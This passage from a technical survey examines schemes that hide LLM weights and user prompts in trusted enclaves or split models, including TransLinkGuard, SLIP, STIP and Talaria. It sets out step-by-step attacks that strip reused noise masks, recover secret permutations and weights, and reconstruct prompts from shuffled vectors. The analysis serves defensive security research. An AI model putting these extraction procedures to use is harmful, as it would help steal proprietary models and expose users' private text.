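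### The price of fresh noise

Designers can counter this by adding a random mask to the activations before they leave the TEE, as do ShadowNet, TransLinkGuard and SLIP, which splits a model between a device and a server. Removing the mask afterwards is difficult. In TransLinkGuard, the mask m hides a, the input to the second feed-forward matrix W_b. To recover aW_b, the TEE has to subtract mW_b, which takes as much work to compute as the product it handed to the accelerator.

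Saini, Jiang and Liu measured the cost in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and an SGX enclave. W_b takes up 112 megabytes per layer in 16-bit form and 224 as the 32-bit integers that modular arithmetic requires, whereas TrustZone typically has 16 to 64 megabytes in all. Multiplying by it took the enclave 70 milliseconds per layer, or more than two seconds per token over 32 layers. For a 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 they put the figure at nearly a second per layer. (They convert this to 32 seconds per token, which would be right for 32 layers. That model has 126, so two minutes is closer.)

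A tempting shortcut is to store a few noise vectors n₁ to n_K along with their products n₁W_b to n_KW_b. For each new token, the TEE picks random coefficients α and mixes the stored vectors:

m = α₁n₁ + … + α_Kn_K

Because multiplication by W_b is linear, mixing the stored products in the same proportions gives the mask's effect:

mW_b = α₁(n₁W_b) + … + α_K(n_KW_b)

The table compares this with fresh noise, for K = 10.

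| | Fresh noise | Ten stored vectors |
|---|---|---|
| TEE memory per layer | 224 MB | 0.7 MB |
| TEE time per layer, one token | 70 ms | 0.23 ms |
| Time to first token, 128-token prompt | 187 s | 3.61 s |
| Tokens per second, eight requests at once | 0.5 | 18.6 |

### Removing noise built from stored vectors

Each mask is a linear combination of the same ten vectors, with new coefficients each time. The same mask practically never appears twice, but all the masks lie in one ten-dimensional subspace. The data have 14,336 dimensions, so the masks hide nothing in the 14,326 dimensions orthogonal to that subspace.

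As a small example of how an attacker can use this, suppose the data have three entries and the TEE stores one noise vector. It adds some multiple of that vector to the input, shuffles the sum with the secret permutation π and returns the result. Given zeros twice, it returns (3, 3, 6) and then (2, 2, 4), so every shuffled mask is evidently a multiple of (1, 1, 2). Given (1, 0, 0), it returns (5, 5, 11). Subtracting (5, 5, 10) leaves (0, 0, 1), and no other multiple of (1, 1, 2) leaves a single 1 among zeros, so π moves the first entry to third place.

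The full attack follows the same plan:

1. The attacker sends zeros in place of a, and the TEE returns mπ, the shuffled mask on its own. With K = 10, eleven or twelve replies are enough to find the whole subspace.
2. The attacker builds a matrix C that turns every vector in that subspace into zero. If the columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace, then C = I − QQᵀ.
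3. The attacker sends eⱼ, which has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The TEE returns (eⱼ + m)π, and multiplying this by C removes the mask and leaves eⱼπC. This is one of the rows of C, and its row number is the position to which π moved entry j.
4. The attacker repeats step 3 for every position.

The attacker doesn't have to know K beforehand, because the number of independent replies to step 1 stops growing when it reaches K.

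Once the attacker has π, they can put the rows of W_b back in order. The TEE's next output arrives in the secret order of the following layer, and the same procedure recovers that order. The attacker can then recover that layer's attention weights and first feed-forward matrices. They repeat this to the end of the network.

Unlike ArrowMatch and Collapse, this attack doesn't use a public model for comparison, so it would also work on a model trained from scratch. It recovers the exact weights rather than an approximation. Saini and colleagues report that the reconstructed Llama 3 solved 82.34% of a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original. Outside the TEE, it generated 240 tokens per second instead of 18.

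The table gives the time to recover the larger permutation in a single layer, with K = 10.

| Model | Width of a | Queries | Minutes per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 14,336 | 14,346 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 21,504 | 21,514 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 28,672 | 28,682 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 53,248 | 53,258 | 100.7 |

Saini and colleagues ran the speed comparison on real SGX hardware but carried out the attacks on a software simulation of the protocol. For the last row, they solved a problem the size of one layer in the 405-billion-parameter model, but they did not extract such a model from a device. At these rates, recovering the larger permutations would take about three hours for all 32 layers of the smallest model and about nine days for all 126 layers of the largest. Their code ran on a single processor thread, so a determined attacker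 could be much faster.

The target also differed slightly from TransLinkGuard as its designers, Li and colleagues, described it. They specify a one-time mask and don't mention mixing masks from a stored set. Saini and colleagues added that shortcut because they think a large model would be too slow without it. A system that uses each mask only once is safe from this attack, although an attacker can still compare its permuted weights with those of a public model.

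### Finding the hidden test inputs

SOTER did use the shortcut to check the accelerator's work, and so did TSQP, according to Saini and colleagues. Every hidden test is a mixture of the same ten stored inputs. An accelerator that could recognise the test inputs could process them correctly and tamper with everything else.

An attacker can learn to recognise the test inputs just by watching. They record two sets of data from the TEE, each covering slightly more than ten unrelated inferences. The test inputs in each set span the same ten-dimensional subspace, while the real activations in one set should have little in common with those in the other. The vectors in the span of both sets are therefore the linear combinations of the ten test inputs, and the attacker finds them by solving a system of linear equations. From then on, a vector is a test if it lies in that subspace and real otherwise.

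In simulation, this identified the tests every time once the attacker had enough recordings. However, Saini and colleagues simulated the real activations by drawing them at random from a normal distribution. An actual network's activations are likely to share some directions across prompts, which could make the tests harder to separate from them.

This attack affects the correctness of answers but doesn't reveal weights, and the remedy takes little compute. Slalom checks the accelerator's result using a secret vector that never leaves the TEE, so an attacker has no test input to find.

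### Larger tables, blocked inputs and single-use masks

Storing more noise vectors delays the attack but doesn't stop it. The success rate stayed at 100% as the number of vectors grew, and the attack time rose only in proportion. A TEE with 128 megabytes of memory has room for at most about 56 vectors per layer in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Even unlimited memory wouldn't solve the problem, because at about 3,200 vectors the table would need as much memory and arithmetic as computing fresh noise, and the masks would still leave more than three-quarters of the dimensions uncovered. Mixing a random subset of the vectors each time doesn't stop the attack either, since every mix lies in the same subspace and the attacker only has to collect more samples.

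The TEE could instead look for suspicious inputs, such as repeated zeros, and stop responding. Saini and colleagues did not test this, but expect it to make the attack harder without fixing the flaw. There is good reason to agree, because an attacker can run the same ordinary prompt several times and subtract the replies from one another. The data cancel, leaving differences between masks, which reveal the subspace just as well as zeros do. The attacker can then apply C to the replies for ordinary text and treat πC as a hidden linear layer with known inputs and outputs. With 14,336 independent tokens, they can solve for πC and match its rows to those of C. This version of the attack is untested, and real activations may be harder to work with than chosen ones, but it uses no input that a filter could reasonably reject.

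That leaves masks that the TEE uses once and discards. The overhead depends on where they are prepared. If the TEE prepares them while the phone is idle, the 8-billion-parameter model needs more than two seconds of processor time for each future token, or over half an hour for a thousand tokens. The TEE can regenerate a mask from a short random seed, but the mask's effect must be stored as 4,096 numbers per layer, or about half a megabyte per token for the whole model. A thousand tokens would fill roughly 500 megabytes, which the TEE could encrypt and keep in ordinary storage.

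The firm's server could prepare the masks instead and send their effects to the phone. This saves the phone's processor that work, but the user must download half a megabyte for every token, and the app stops working offline once the downloaded supply runs out. Saini and colleagues call the dependence on a network the main drawback.

CoreGuard would avoid most of this overhead because only one of its layers needs fresh noise. Computing that noise during inference would add roughly six seconds to the processing of a 128-token prompt, rather than three minutes, based on the measurements above.

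## Splitting a model between a device and a server

If the firm's server already prepares fresh masks for every token, the firm could keep the hidden part of the model there too and do without a TEE on the phone. Someone who dismantles the phone then finds no secret weights or keys, so the physical attacks that designers of TEE partitions usually leave out of their threat models no longer matter. The firm can also limit how many queries each user makes. But the app stops working offline, and every exchange between the hidden and exposed parts must cross a network.

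### How SLIP divides a weight matrix

*SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping a small part of selected weight matrices on the server, instead of whole layers. It finds this part with singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-1 components, each with an input direction, an output direction and a singular value that measures its strength. The directions of different components are perpendicular. The server keeps the sum of the strongest components, W_server, and the device gets the sum of the others, W_device.

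Suppose W has the rows (5, 3) and (3, 5). Its singular values are 8 and 2. The stronger component has the rows (4, 4) and (4, 4), and the weaker one has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). For the input X = (2, 1), XW = (13, 11). The server's stronger component contributes (12, 12), and the device's weaker component contributes (1, −1).

If the server sent X unmasked, a thief could collect inputs and outputs and solve for W. SLIP therefore hides X in the same way as Slalom:

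1. Before the request, the server picks a random mask R and computes RW_device.
2. It sends X + R to the device and computes XW_server itself.
3. The device returns (X + R)W_device.
4. The server subtracts RW_device, adds XW_server and applies the activation function.

With R = (40, 75), the device receives (42, 76) and returns (−34, 34). The server subtracts (−35, 35), which leaves (1, −1), and adds (12, 12) to get (13, 11). Like Slalom, the real system uses modular arithmetic, so it must first round the weights and activations to whole numbers. Apart from this rounding, the split doesn't reduce accuracy, because the mask cancels exactly.

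The server does little computation if it keeps only a few components. With 50 components of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it does about 410,000 multiplications per token, compared with 16.8 million for the whole matrix.

### What a thief can do with the remaining components

Refael and colleagues removed components from Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Phi-2 and GPT-2 Small and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. In each model, removing fewer than ten components from one layer could raise perplexity from about 10 to several thousand, though the effect depended on the type of layer. In a separate test, skipping early blocks did the most damage, followed by skipping the last ones. They therefore suggest splitting the matrices at both ends of the network and leaving the middle on the device.

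They then tried to repair the exposed part of Phi-2 by training LoRA adapters on a public instruction dataset for ten epochs. This failed when the device held between 92% and 97.5% of the model's parameters, but repair became easier when it held more.

This attacker knew nothing about the missing components, but the exposed ones narrow down what they can be. In the small example, the device's component lies along (1, −1), so the missing one must lie along the perpendicular direction, (1, 1). A thief then needs only its strength, which a few queries can reveal. Refael and colleagues recognise this problem and conclude that the server must keep more than one component.

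The same reasoning still helps a thief when the server keeps 50 components. In a square 4,096-wide matrix, the exposed components occupy 4,046 input directions and 4,046 output directions, so the missing ones must lie in the remaining 50 of each. Unless rounding has blurred these directions, the thief has to find only a 50 × 50 table of numbers, or 2,500 unknowns instead of 16.8 million. Training only those numbers might take much less data than the repair test used, but Refael and colleagues did not try it.

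Removing the strongest components is a form of low-rank mask. If the firm fine-tuned a public model, a thief can also fill in the missing components with the public model's weights, as in the attack on ArrowCloak.

### What SLIP's security proof assumes

Refael and colleagues prove that taking part in the protocol gives the device's owner no useful information beyond the exposed weights and the model's answers. The proof assumes that the split is *safe*, meaning that a thief with the exposed weights could do no better than one who only queries the model. They hypothesize that all large language models have a safe split, and support this with experiments such as the repair test.

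The proof also assumes that the device follows the protocol. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025), a formal follow-up by an overlapping team, extends the proof to a device that returns wrong results. The server checks the results with the same kind of randomised test as Slalom. With t random tests per layer and arithmetic modulo a prime p, the chance of accepting a wrong answer from an L-layer network is at most L/pᵗ.

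In the original SLIP, the server sends activations unmasked whenever the next layer runs entirely on the device, so a thief sees what enters and leaves each series of split layers. If the series is a single layer, the thief can solve for its weights. Splitting several whole blocks in a row makes this much harder, but the original proof assumes the server's intermediate messages are random numbers, so it doesn't cover the unmasked ones. Jain and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting every layer, which requires more exchanges between device and server.

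Both proofs require a fresh, uniformly random mask each time. To prepare one, the server must compute RW_device, which takes as many multiplications as the product it offloads to the device. Refael and colleagues estimate speed for a configuration that splits 70 of 224 layers, which means the server would do about 31% of the model's matrix arithmetic in advance.

SLIP's estimate that only 1.5% of the operations stay on the server leaves out this work. For the estimate, each mask is built from 50 noise vectors, whose effects are apparently stored. If the server reuses the same 50 vectors, the masks cover only 50 of 4,096 dimensions and an attacker can remove them, as with the stored noise in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*. SLIP therefore can't have both the security of its proof and the low server workload of its speed estimate.

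### Why round trips limit speed

Refael and colleagues estimate speed with a simulation that treats Llama 2 as a stack of plain 4,096-wide layers. They put one pass at 222 milliseconds, with 150 for computation on the device, 0.7 for computation on the server and 71 for data transfer. But 71 milliseconds covers only a single exchange of a 4,096-number vector, with a network delay of 35 milliseconds in each direction. Seventy split layers need 70 exchanges, which would take about five seconds per token. A real transformer could combine some exchanges, since queries, keys and values share an input, but ten split blocks would still need about 40, which would take nearly three seconds.

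Even a lighter design is slow. Suppose the device and server each send the other one hidden vector at each of 32 layers. A vector of 4,096 four-byte numbers is about 16 kilobytes, so the total is about one megabyte per generated token. Sending this takes 0.04 seconds at the 25 megabytes per second that Refael and colleagues assume. The table adds the delay for three connections. The shortest and longest delays come from tests of STIP, another split system.

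| Network delay in each direction | Delay over 32 exchanges | Time to send 1 MB | Total per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms (wired, STIP) | 0.64 s | 0.04 s | 0.68 s |
| 35 ms (SLIP's assumption) | 2.24 s | 0.04 s | 2.28 s |
| 250 ms (wireless, STIP) | 16.00 s | 0.04 s | 16.04 s |

On the 35-millisecond connection, halving the number of exchanges would save more than a second per token, while doubling the bandwidth would save only about 0.02 seconds. Compressing the vectors would also save little time.

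When reading the prompt, the model processes its tokens together, so a prompt of 128 tokens needs the same 32 exchanges but 134 megabytes of data, which would take 5.4 seconds to send. The volume of data also matters more in work such as indexing a large set of documents, because the device can send vectors from many documents in one exchange. Refael and colleagues suggest using SLIP for such jobs, and advise splitting only a few layers when users need answers immediately.

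### How STIP divides the model, data and keys

STIP needs only one exchange per token. It is meant for a developer who rents computing power from a cloud company and doesn't want that company to see the model or the users' data. The device belongs to the user, and the server is untrusted.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, in *STIP*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, divide the system among three parties:

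- **The developer** owns the original weights and creates the secret permutations.
- **The cloud company** holds the shuffled weights and runs them on its graphics cards.
- **The user** holds the text, the layer that turns tokens into vectors, and the permutations for the model's input and output.

The user's device turns the prompt into vectors, shuffles them and sends them to the cloud. The shuffles cancel inside the transformer, as in permutation locking. The cloud returns shuffled scores for the next token, and the device puts them back in order. Only the developer knows the permutations used between layers. The scheme assumes that the developer and the cloud company don't share their secrets, because together they could undo the shuffling of the user's data.

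A cloud company that also signed up as a user would get the input and output permutations and could run the locked model itself. To prevent this, STIP can run four operations in TEEs whose functions the developer controls. A TEE on the user's side prepares the input vectors and restores the output order. Another on the cloud server computes softmax in the first layer and the final normalisation in the last layer. The user-side TEE also multiplies each token's vector by a secret number that changes with every request, so an attacker can't learn the input permutation by comparing prompts with their shuffled vectors.

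Using TEEs only at the two ends of the model adds little delay. In a test with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, this raised the running time from 8.64 to 9.45 seconds, while using a TEE in every layer raised it to 31.32 seconds. Network delay depends on the user's connection. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, each additional token took about 12 milliseconds when the cloud ran the whole model unprotected, 30 with STIP on a wired connection and 510 with STIP on a wireless one.

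Yuan and colleagues also ran STIP for three months on a commercial cloud platform, with a proprietary 70-billion-parameter model that answered questions about private documents. They kept ten shuffled versions of the model, each with its own permutations. The system processed more than 100 million tokens at an average of about 105 milliseconds each, which was 12% slower than the unprotected service but fast enough for real use. The researchers reported no privacy incidents, but this is weak evidence of security because a cloud company could copy the weights or reconstruct prompts without anyone noticing.

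To test whether the shuffled weights were useful to a thief, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a shuffled GPT-2. Its perplexity stayed above 900, compared with 31 for the original and 538 for a model trained from scratch. As in the early tests of permutation locking, the attacker didn't first try to restore the weights' original order. Yuan and colleagues built the two services that motivated STIP, a campus chatbot and a car assistant, by fine-tuning public models. Comparing the shuffled weights with those models could reveal the original order. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026), which proposes a different way of disguising data, also concludes that STIP's security collapses for open-source models.

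### Recovering prompts from shuffled data

The user's text is also at risk. In *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) recovered prompts from shuffled hidden vectors without working out the permutation.

The attack works because, in most language models, a token's hidden vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. The cloud company runs each possible first token through the model and compares the resulting vector with the one it received. Because the order of the numbers is secret, it sorts both vectors before comparing them. Once it has found the first token, it tries every possible second token, and so on. The number of trials therefore grows in proportion to the prompt's length instead of exponentially. A language model can suggest likely tokens to try first, which reduces the search to about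 100 candidates per token.

In *Hidden No More* (ICML 2025), Thomas and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens, using Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). When each vector had its own secret order, they recovered more than 99% of the prompts perfectly from the earlier layers, and slightly fewer from the later ones. When the order of the tokens was secret too, they still recovered between 97.6% and 99.9%.

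In STIP, the cloud company doesn't have the layer that turns tokens into vectors. But Thomas and colleagues point out that many models reuse that layer's weights in their output layer, which the cloud does have in shuffled form. Since STIP also shuffles the vocabulary, the cloud might at first recover the text with each token replaced by another, as in a simple substitution cipher.

The designers had already published their main answer to such attacks before the attack appeared. *Secure Transformer Inference Protocol* (2023), the first STIP paper, cites the number of possible permutations, as the permutation-locking papers do. It also argues that a shuffled vector is on average no more strongly correlated with the original than a random projection onto a single number. The 2026 paper repeats both arguments. Thomas and colleagues reply that a single number can be enough to identify a token.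 The cloud has a complete list of possible tokens, and a number can pick out one of them in the same way that an identity number can pick a person out of a list, even though it contains very little information about that person.

Yuan and colleagues also suggest changing the permutations regularly. This protects a user whose permutation has leaked, but it doesn't stop an attack that only compares sorted values. The secret scaling offers little extra protection in the original transformer design, because the first normalisation removes it and the following layers run on vectors that are only shuffled. The user-side TEE hides the input layer, which makes the attack harder to start. Thomas and colleagues did not test that version of STIP.

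Mixing the numbers as well as shuffling them prevents an attacker from directly comparing sorted numbers, but *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) describes an attack on some schemes that do both. The attack targets the keys and values a model stores for earlier tokens. The attacker uses known examples to undo the mixing, then matches the remaining sets of numbers with a dictionary made from a public model.

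### Keeping the user's data in a confidential virtual machine

*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), presented at the ACL conference on computational linguistics, describes Talaria, which protects the user's data from a provider that owns the model. The provider keeps the weights on its ordinary graphics cards. The prompt, the answer and the stored keys and values stay in a confidential virtual machine in the provider's cloud. The client checks that machine's software by attestation before sending any data.

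The virtual machine computes attention and normalisation, chooses each token, and sends masked data to the graphics cards for every multiplication by weights. This takes several exchanges per layer, but the delay is much shorter inside one data centre than between a phone and a distant server.

The virtual machine avoids computing a full product for every mask by creating a set of noise vectors at the start and sending them to the graphics card, which returns their products with the weights. Each mask is R = PB, where the rows of B are the noise vectors and P contains new secret coefficients. In Huang and colleagues' tests, attackers' accuracy at reconstructing tokens fell from over 97.5% to an average of 1.34%.

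However, the design requires fewer noise vectors than the data have dimensions, and the provider knows all of them. It can therefore find a vector n for which Bn = 0, and then

(X + R)n = Xn + PBn = Xn

The mask disappears, and the provider learns at least one exact number about each token's hidden vector. New coefficients don't prevent this, because every mask is a combination of the same known vectors. If one number can identify a token, as Thomas and colleagues argue, an attack using this equation might recover far more than 1.34%.

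Huang and colleagues limit the number of noise vectors to protect the provider's weights, since a full set of products would let the client solve for W. But the virtual machine also has access to the unmasked input and output of every linear layer, which would be enough to solve for the weights. The provider therefore allows only approved software in the virtual machine, and its weights stay secret only if the client can't extract these inputs and outputs.

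## How protection is measured

Researchers judge partitions by several measures and set baselines differently, so two papers can report very different results for similar levels of protection.

### What the measures count

| Measure | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate accuracy | Test questions the copy answers correctly | Whether it repeats the victim's mistakes, or can do anything else |
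| Agreement | Test inputs on which copy and victim give the same answer, right or wrong | Whether the differences matter to the thief |
| Multiple of the black-box baseline | The copy's accuracy divided by that of a copy built without the offloaded weights | How high the multiple could go |
| Share of weights or permutations recovered | Values or positions the attacker reconstructed correctly | Whether the result works as a model |
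| Queries | Questions the attacker asked the victim | How much each answer reveals |

Whether an attacker needs a copied model to be accurate or to agree with the original depends on their aim. A rival who copies an insurer's claims model wants the copy to assess claims correctly and has no use for the original's mistakes. A fraudster wants the copy to reproduce those mistakes, because the insurer's model may also accept a false claim that the copy accepts. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) treats these as separate aims, theft and reconnaissance, and calls agreement *fidelity*.

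According to the same paper, a copy trained on the victim's answers won't match the victim exactly, because small random variations in a graphics card's arithmetic are enough to make two otherwise identical training runs produce different models. Agreement of 95% therefore doesn't mean that a defence protected the other 5%. Reconstructing the network directly avoids this problem, and gave 100% agreement in the paper's tests.

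A high share of recovered permutations can also make an attack look more successful than it is. Liu and colleagues put 99.98% of the columns in the right order when they attacked the rank-512 version of ArrowCloak, but their copy agreed with the victim model no more often than chance.

Query limits are hard to compare because researchers usually express them as a share of the training data. The 1% limit that Zhou and colleagues used allows about 3,900 labelled examples for MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, but only about 670 for SST-2. Query limits also don't stop attacks that make no queries, such as ArrowRevelio.

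### Equal accuracy with different answers

In one test, Zhang and colleagues attacked a VGG16 image classifier protected by ShadowNet. The stolen copy had almost the same accuracy as the victim model on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100 (72.85% versus 73.03%), but the two models gave the same answer on only 89.50% of the images.

They therefore disagreed on 1,050 images, although the victim had only 18 more correct answers than the copy. If both gave different wrong answers on 450 of those images, the victim alone would be right on 309 and the copy alone on 291. The accuracies are close because these two counts nearly cancel. Two models with these accuracies could agree on as few as 4,588 images.

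ShadowNet probably didn't cause all the disagreement between the attacker's model and the victim. With no defence, the two agreed on 93.92% of the images, whereas an exact copy would agree on all of them. The experiment apparently changed even the unprotected model by training it further.

### Multiples of the black-box baseline

The same multiple of the black-box baseline can mean almost no theft or almost complete theft, depending on the multiple for models with no defence. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on ResNet34 and VGG19, surrogates built against TEESlice averaged 1.45 times the baseline, while models with no defence averaged 5.01 times. When Zhou and colleagues ran their Collapse attack on older masks, the surrogates also averaged 1.45 times the baseline, but models with no defence averaged only 1.46 times.

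Results are easier to compare as a share of the gap between the two baselines. The attacker closed about 11% of that gap against TEESlice and 98% against the older masks.

Averages can also hide a leak. The row-and-column mixing scheme that Zhou and colleagues proposed averaged 1.00 over nine tests, the score for perfect protection, but only because three results were below 1.00. A thief could avoid those lower scores by ignoring the disguised weights, and counting those three results as 1.00 raises the average to 1.06. The highest result was 1.31, for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on SST-2, which could reflect a real leak or a weak baseline.

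### How researchers set the baseline

The black-box baseline depends on the model the attacker starts from, the amount of labelled data, what the app returns, and how good the attacker's training method is.

The starting model can change the result nearly threefold. Zhang and colleagues attacked a TEESlice version of VGG16 on CIFAR-100 with three starting networks, none of which contained private weights. The surrogate reached 6.38% when it started from a public VGG16, 9.78% when it copied TEESlice's own structure, and 18.44% when it started from a plain ResNet18. Their black-box baseline for the same task was 10.93%. Using 18.44% as the baseline instead would reduce the multiple for an unprotected model from 6.7 to 3.9.

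Different research groups also get different baselines for similar tests. For a ViT on CIFAR-100 with query budgets of about 1%, Wang and colleagues reported a baseline of 44.08%, and Zhou and colleagues reported 68.44%. Complete theft therefore scores about 2.1 times the baseline in Wang's paper and 1.3 times in Zhou's.

For the small Qwen2.5 model on SST-2, Zhou and colleagues' black-box attacker scored 51.17%, about the same as guessing. A pretrained language model can normally learn to tell positive sentences from negative ones from a few hundred examples, so the attacker's training recipe was probably poor. The Collapse attack on ArrowCloak reached 94.14% on this task, which is 1.84 times the black-box score. If a better recipe had raised the black-box score to 85%, the ratio would have been 1.11.

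A weak baseline makes an attack look more powerful than it is. It also exaggerates the benefit of shielding, because the firm may believe that a thief without the weights would have a useless model. A fairer baseline would be the best surrogate anyone can build without the offloaded weights, after trying several starting models and training methods.

### Apps that return only a label

Zhang and colleagues assume that apps return only a label, based on their survey of 24 Android apps, none of which returned probabilities. They searched Google Play and two Chinese app stores for the three most downloaded apps for each of eight tasks, and checked by hand what each app returned.

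The survey is narrow. Its tasks involve reading text and identity cards, recognising speech, and detecting faces or hands. It lists only 20 different app names, because some face-recognition apps appear under more than one task. It also covers what the apps return, but a phone's owner can read anything outside the TEE, so the probabilities stay secret only if the TEE chooses the label itself.

The assumption is less convincing for language models. Each token is a kind of label, so a 200-token answer provides 200 labels, each with the preceding text as its input. Many apps also pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the owner can estimate those probabilities by repeating a prompt and counting the results. If a token has a 30% chance of coming next, a thousand repetitions will usually give an estimate within three percentage points.

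An app that always picks the most likely token prevents this. An app that picks tokens outside the TEE exposes the scores for the whole vocabulary, which Carlini and colleagues' attack on the last layer requires.

In a survey of AI on mobile devices, Huang and colleagues cite Google's Gemma 4 E2B and E4B as signs that generative and reasoning models are moving onto phones. If a model prints its reasoning, a thief can train on the intermediate steps as well as the answer. The black-box baseline could therefore be much higher for such a model than for a classifier that returns one word, leaving less for any partition to protect.

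### ArrowCloak under four attacks

ArrowCloak shows how much the result depends on the attack.

| Attack | How it treats the mask | Result against ArrowCloak |
|---|---|---|
| Direct training, tested by Zhou and colleagues | Ignores it | 0.66 times the black-box baseline |
| ArrowMatch, by Wang and colleagues | Compares each column with the public model | 1.10 times the baseline |
| ArrowRevelio, by Liu and colleagues | Removes the direction that all columns share | Copies of three classifiers agreed with their victims on 94% to 99.5% of inputs |
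| Collapse, by Zhou and colleagues | Compares recordings made under different keys | 1.45 times the baseline, compared with 1.46 for no defence |

ArrowCloak's designers built it specifically to stop ArrowMatch, and the first two results alone would have made it seem nearly as effective as full shielding.

A successful attack proves that a defence fails under the test conditions, but an unsuccessful one may only mean that the attacker used the wrong method. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend testing a defence against *adaptive attacks*, which are designed with full knowledge of how the defence works. The attacker should have the public model and be able to analyse all the exposed weights together, rather than one column at a time.

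A good first target for testing is whatever lets the TEE undo the mask with little computation. In ArrowCloak, this includes the vector that all of a layer's columns share. Liu and colleagues advise designers who reuse a small secret in this way to test whether an attacker can estimate or remove it.

Designers could also give the attacker some of the keys. Revealing the row mixing in Zhou and colleagues' scheme, for example, would show how much of the protection depends on keeping it secret.

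### What a formal guarantee would say

Testing can only rule out the attacks that researchers have tried. A formal guarantee would cover every attack within stated limits, including those nobody has thought of. Zhou and colleagues define such limits through a *security game*:

1. The firm fine-tunes a public model and releases it under a particular masking scheme.
2. The attacker receives the public model, a full description of the scheme without its keys, and up to B labelled examples. They can also see the app's normal outputs.
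3. The attacker records up to T differently masked versions of the model, including the data sent to the accelerator and the results it computes.
4. They use any method that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the work doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem, to produce a surrogate.
5. The attacker wins if

accuracy of surrogate ≥ accuracy of victim − δ

For classification, Zhou and colleagues set δ to five percentage points. The game leaves open whether the app's outputs are labels, text or probabilities.

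A guarantee would state that no attacker with budgets T and B can win, except with a very small probability. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, combining two masks makes a model no easier to steal than using either mask alone, but they don't prove such a guarantee for any scheme.

The reason is that a thief who faces only the first mask could add the second one and then use any attack that breaks the combination. The proof requires that the thief can imitate everything an attacker on the combination would see, which may be harder for a thief who faces only the second mask. Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't show that the combination is secure, and Collapse breaks the combination of all four older masks.

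The game's definition of success also has limits. An unprotected BERT model scored 93.16% on SST-2, and the black-box attacker scored 58.20%. An attacker whose copy scored 87% would lose the game despite closing about 82% of the gap between those scores. If B is large enough to train a good copy from scratch, the attacker wins even when the whole model is inside the TEE.

A more useful guarantee would compare the attacker with someone who sees only the app's outputs. Refael and colleagues' proof for SLIP makes this comparison, but it assumes that the weights left on the device are safe to expose.

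The game also assumes an honest-but-curious attacker, so it doesn't cover an attacker who feeds the TEE made-up data, as in the attack on TransLinkGuard's stored noise.

### Text generation and larger models

Most tests of weight masks use classification tasks and fairly small models. Zhou and colleagues used models with between 86 million and 1.54 billion parameters. Two were Qwen2.5 models, which can write text, but Zhou and colleagues tested them only on classifying sentences.

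Some researchers have tested broader abilities. CoreGuard's tests included school mathematics, and SOLID's covered a range of benchmarks with models of up to 70 billion parameters. But CoreGuard's attacker didn't try to unscramble the weights, and SOLID's attacker started the hidden layers from random values. The attack on TransLinkGuard's stored noise did combine an adaptive method with a reasoning test.

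Agreement is also harder to interpret when a model writes text. Suppose a copy picks the same next token as the victim 99% of the time when both have the same preceding text. If the mismatches are independent, the chance that the two produce an identical 200-token answer is about 13%. The copy's answer could be just as good in different words, so exact agreement would underestimate how much of the victim's ability was stolen.

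Accuracy on one task can overstate how much of a model's ability an attacker has stolen. A copy trained to recognise positive sentences might match the victim on SST-2, a sentiment benchmark, but be unable to hold a conversation. That would satisfy an attacker who wanted a sentiment classifier, but not one who wanted a general language model. To measure the theft of general ability, researchers would need to test the copy on writing and reasoning tasks that the attacker hadn't trained it for.

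## Latency and memory costs

A partition is only worthwhile if it is faster than running the whole model in the TEE or needs less secure memory. A partitioned model can spend most of its time on steps that involve hardly any multiplication, so counting the multiplications that stay in the TEE, as designers often do, can misstate the time saved.

### The parts of one inference

The time for one inference is roughly

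T = T_TEE + N × s + D/B + T_acc + T_mask

- T_TEE is the time the TEE spends on its own layers and on light steps such as activation functions.
- N is the number of switches between the secure and normal worlds, and s is the time for each.
- D is the amount of data that crosses the boundary, and B is the rate at which the system copies it and, where necessary, encrypts it.
- T_acc is the accelerator's computing time.
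- T_mask is the time for masking data and recovering the correct results.

The times add up because each layer needs the previous layer's result, so the TEE and the accelerator mostly wait for each other.

Suppose a 128-token prompt passes through a 4,096-wide layer whose weights have a rank-8 mask. Wu and colleagues timed the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on a prompt of this length, and it took 30.06 seconds on the CPU and 1.94 seconds on the NPU. The layer has about 1/480 of that model's weights, so its share of those times is about 63 milliseconds on the CPU and 4 milliseconds on the NPU. The table estimates the time for the partitioned layer.

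| Part | Assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Switches | Two, at 0.1 ms each | 0.2 ms |
| Transfer | 4.2 MB in total, at the 1 GB per second that *CoreGuard* gives for TrustZone | 4.2 ms |
| Accelerator | 1/480 of 1.94 seconds | 4.0 ms |
| Masking and recovery | The TEE multiplies at the CPU's rate and has stored the effects of its noise | 0.3 ms |
| Total | | 8.7 ms |

The partitioned layer would run about seven times as fast as the same layer in the TEE. The estimated recovery time is optimistic, though, because Zhou and colleagues needed 9.51 milliseconds to remove a rank-4 mask from a similar amount of data, which would double the total time and halve the speedup. Computing the effect of fresh noise during the request would eliminate the speedup, because it requires a full-sized multiplication.

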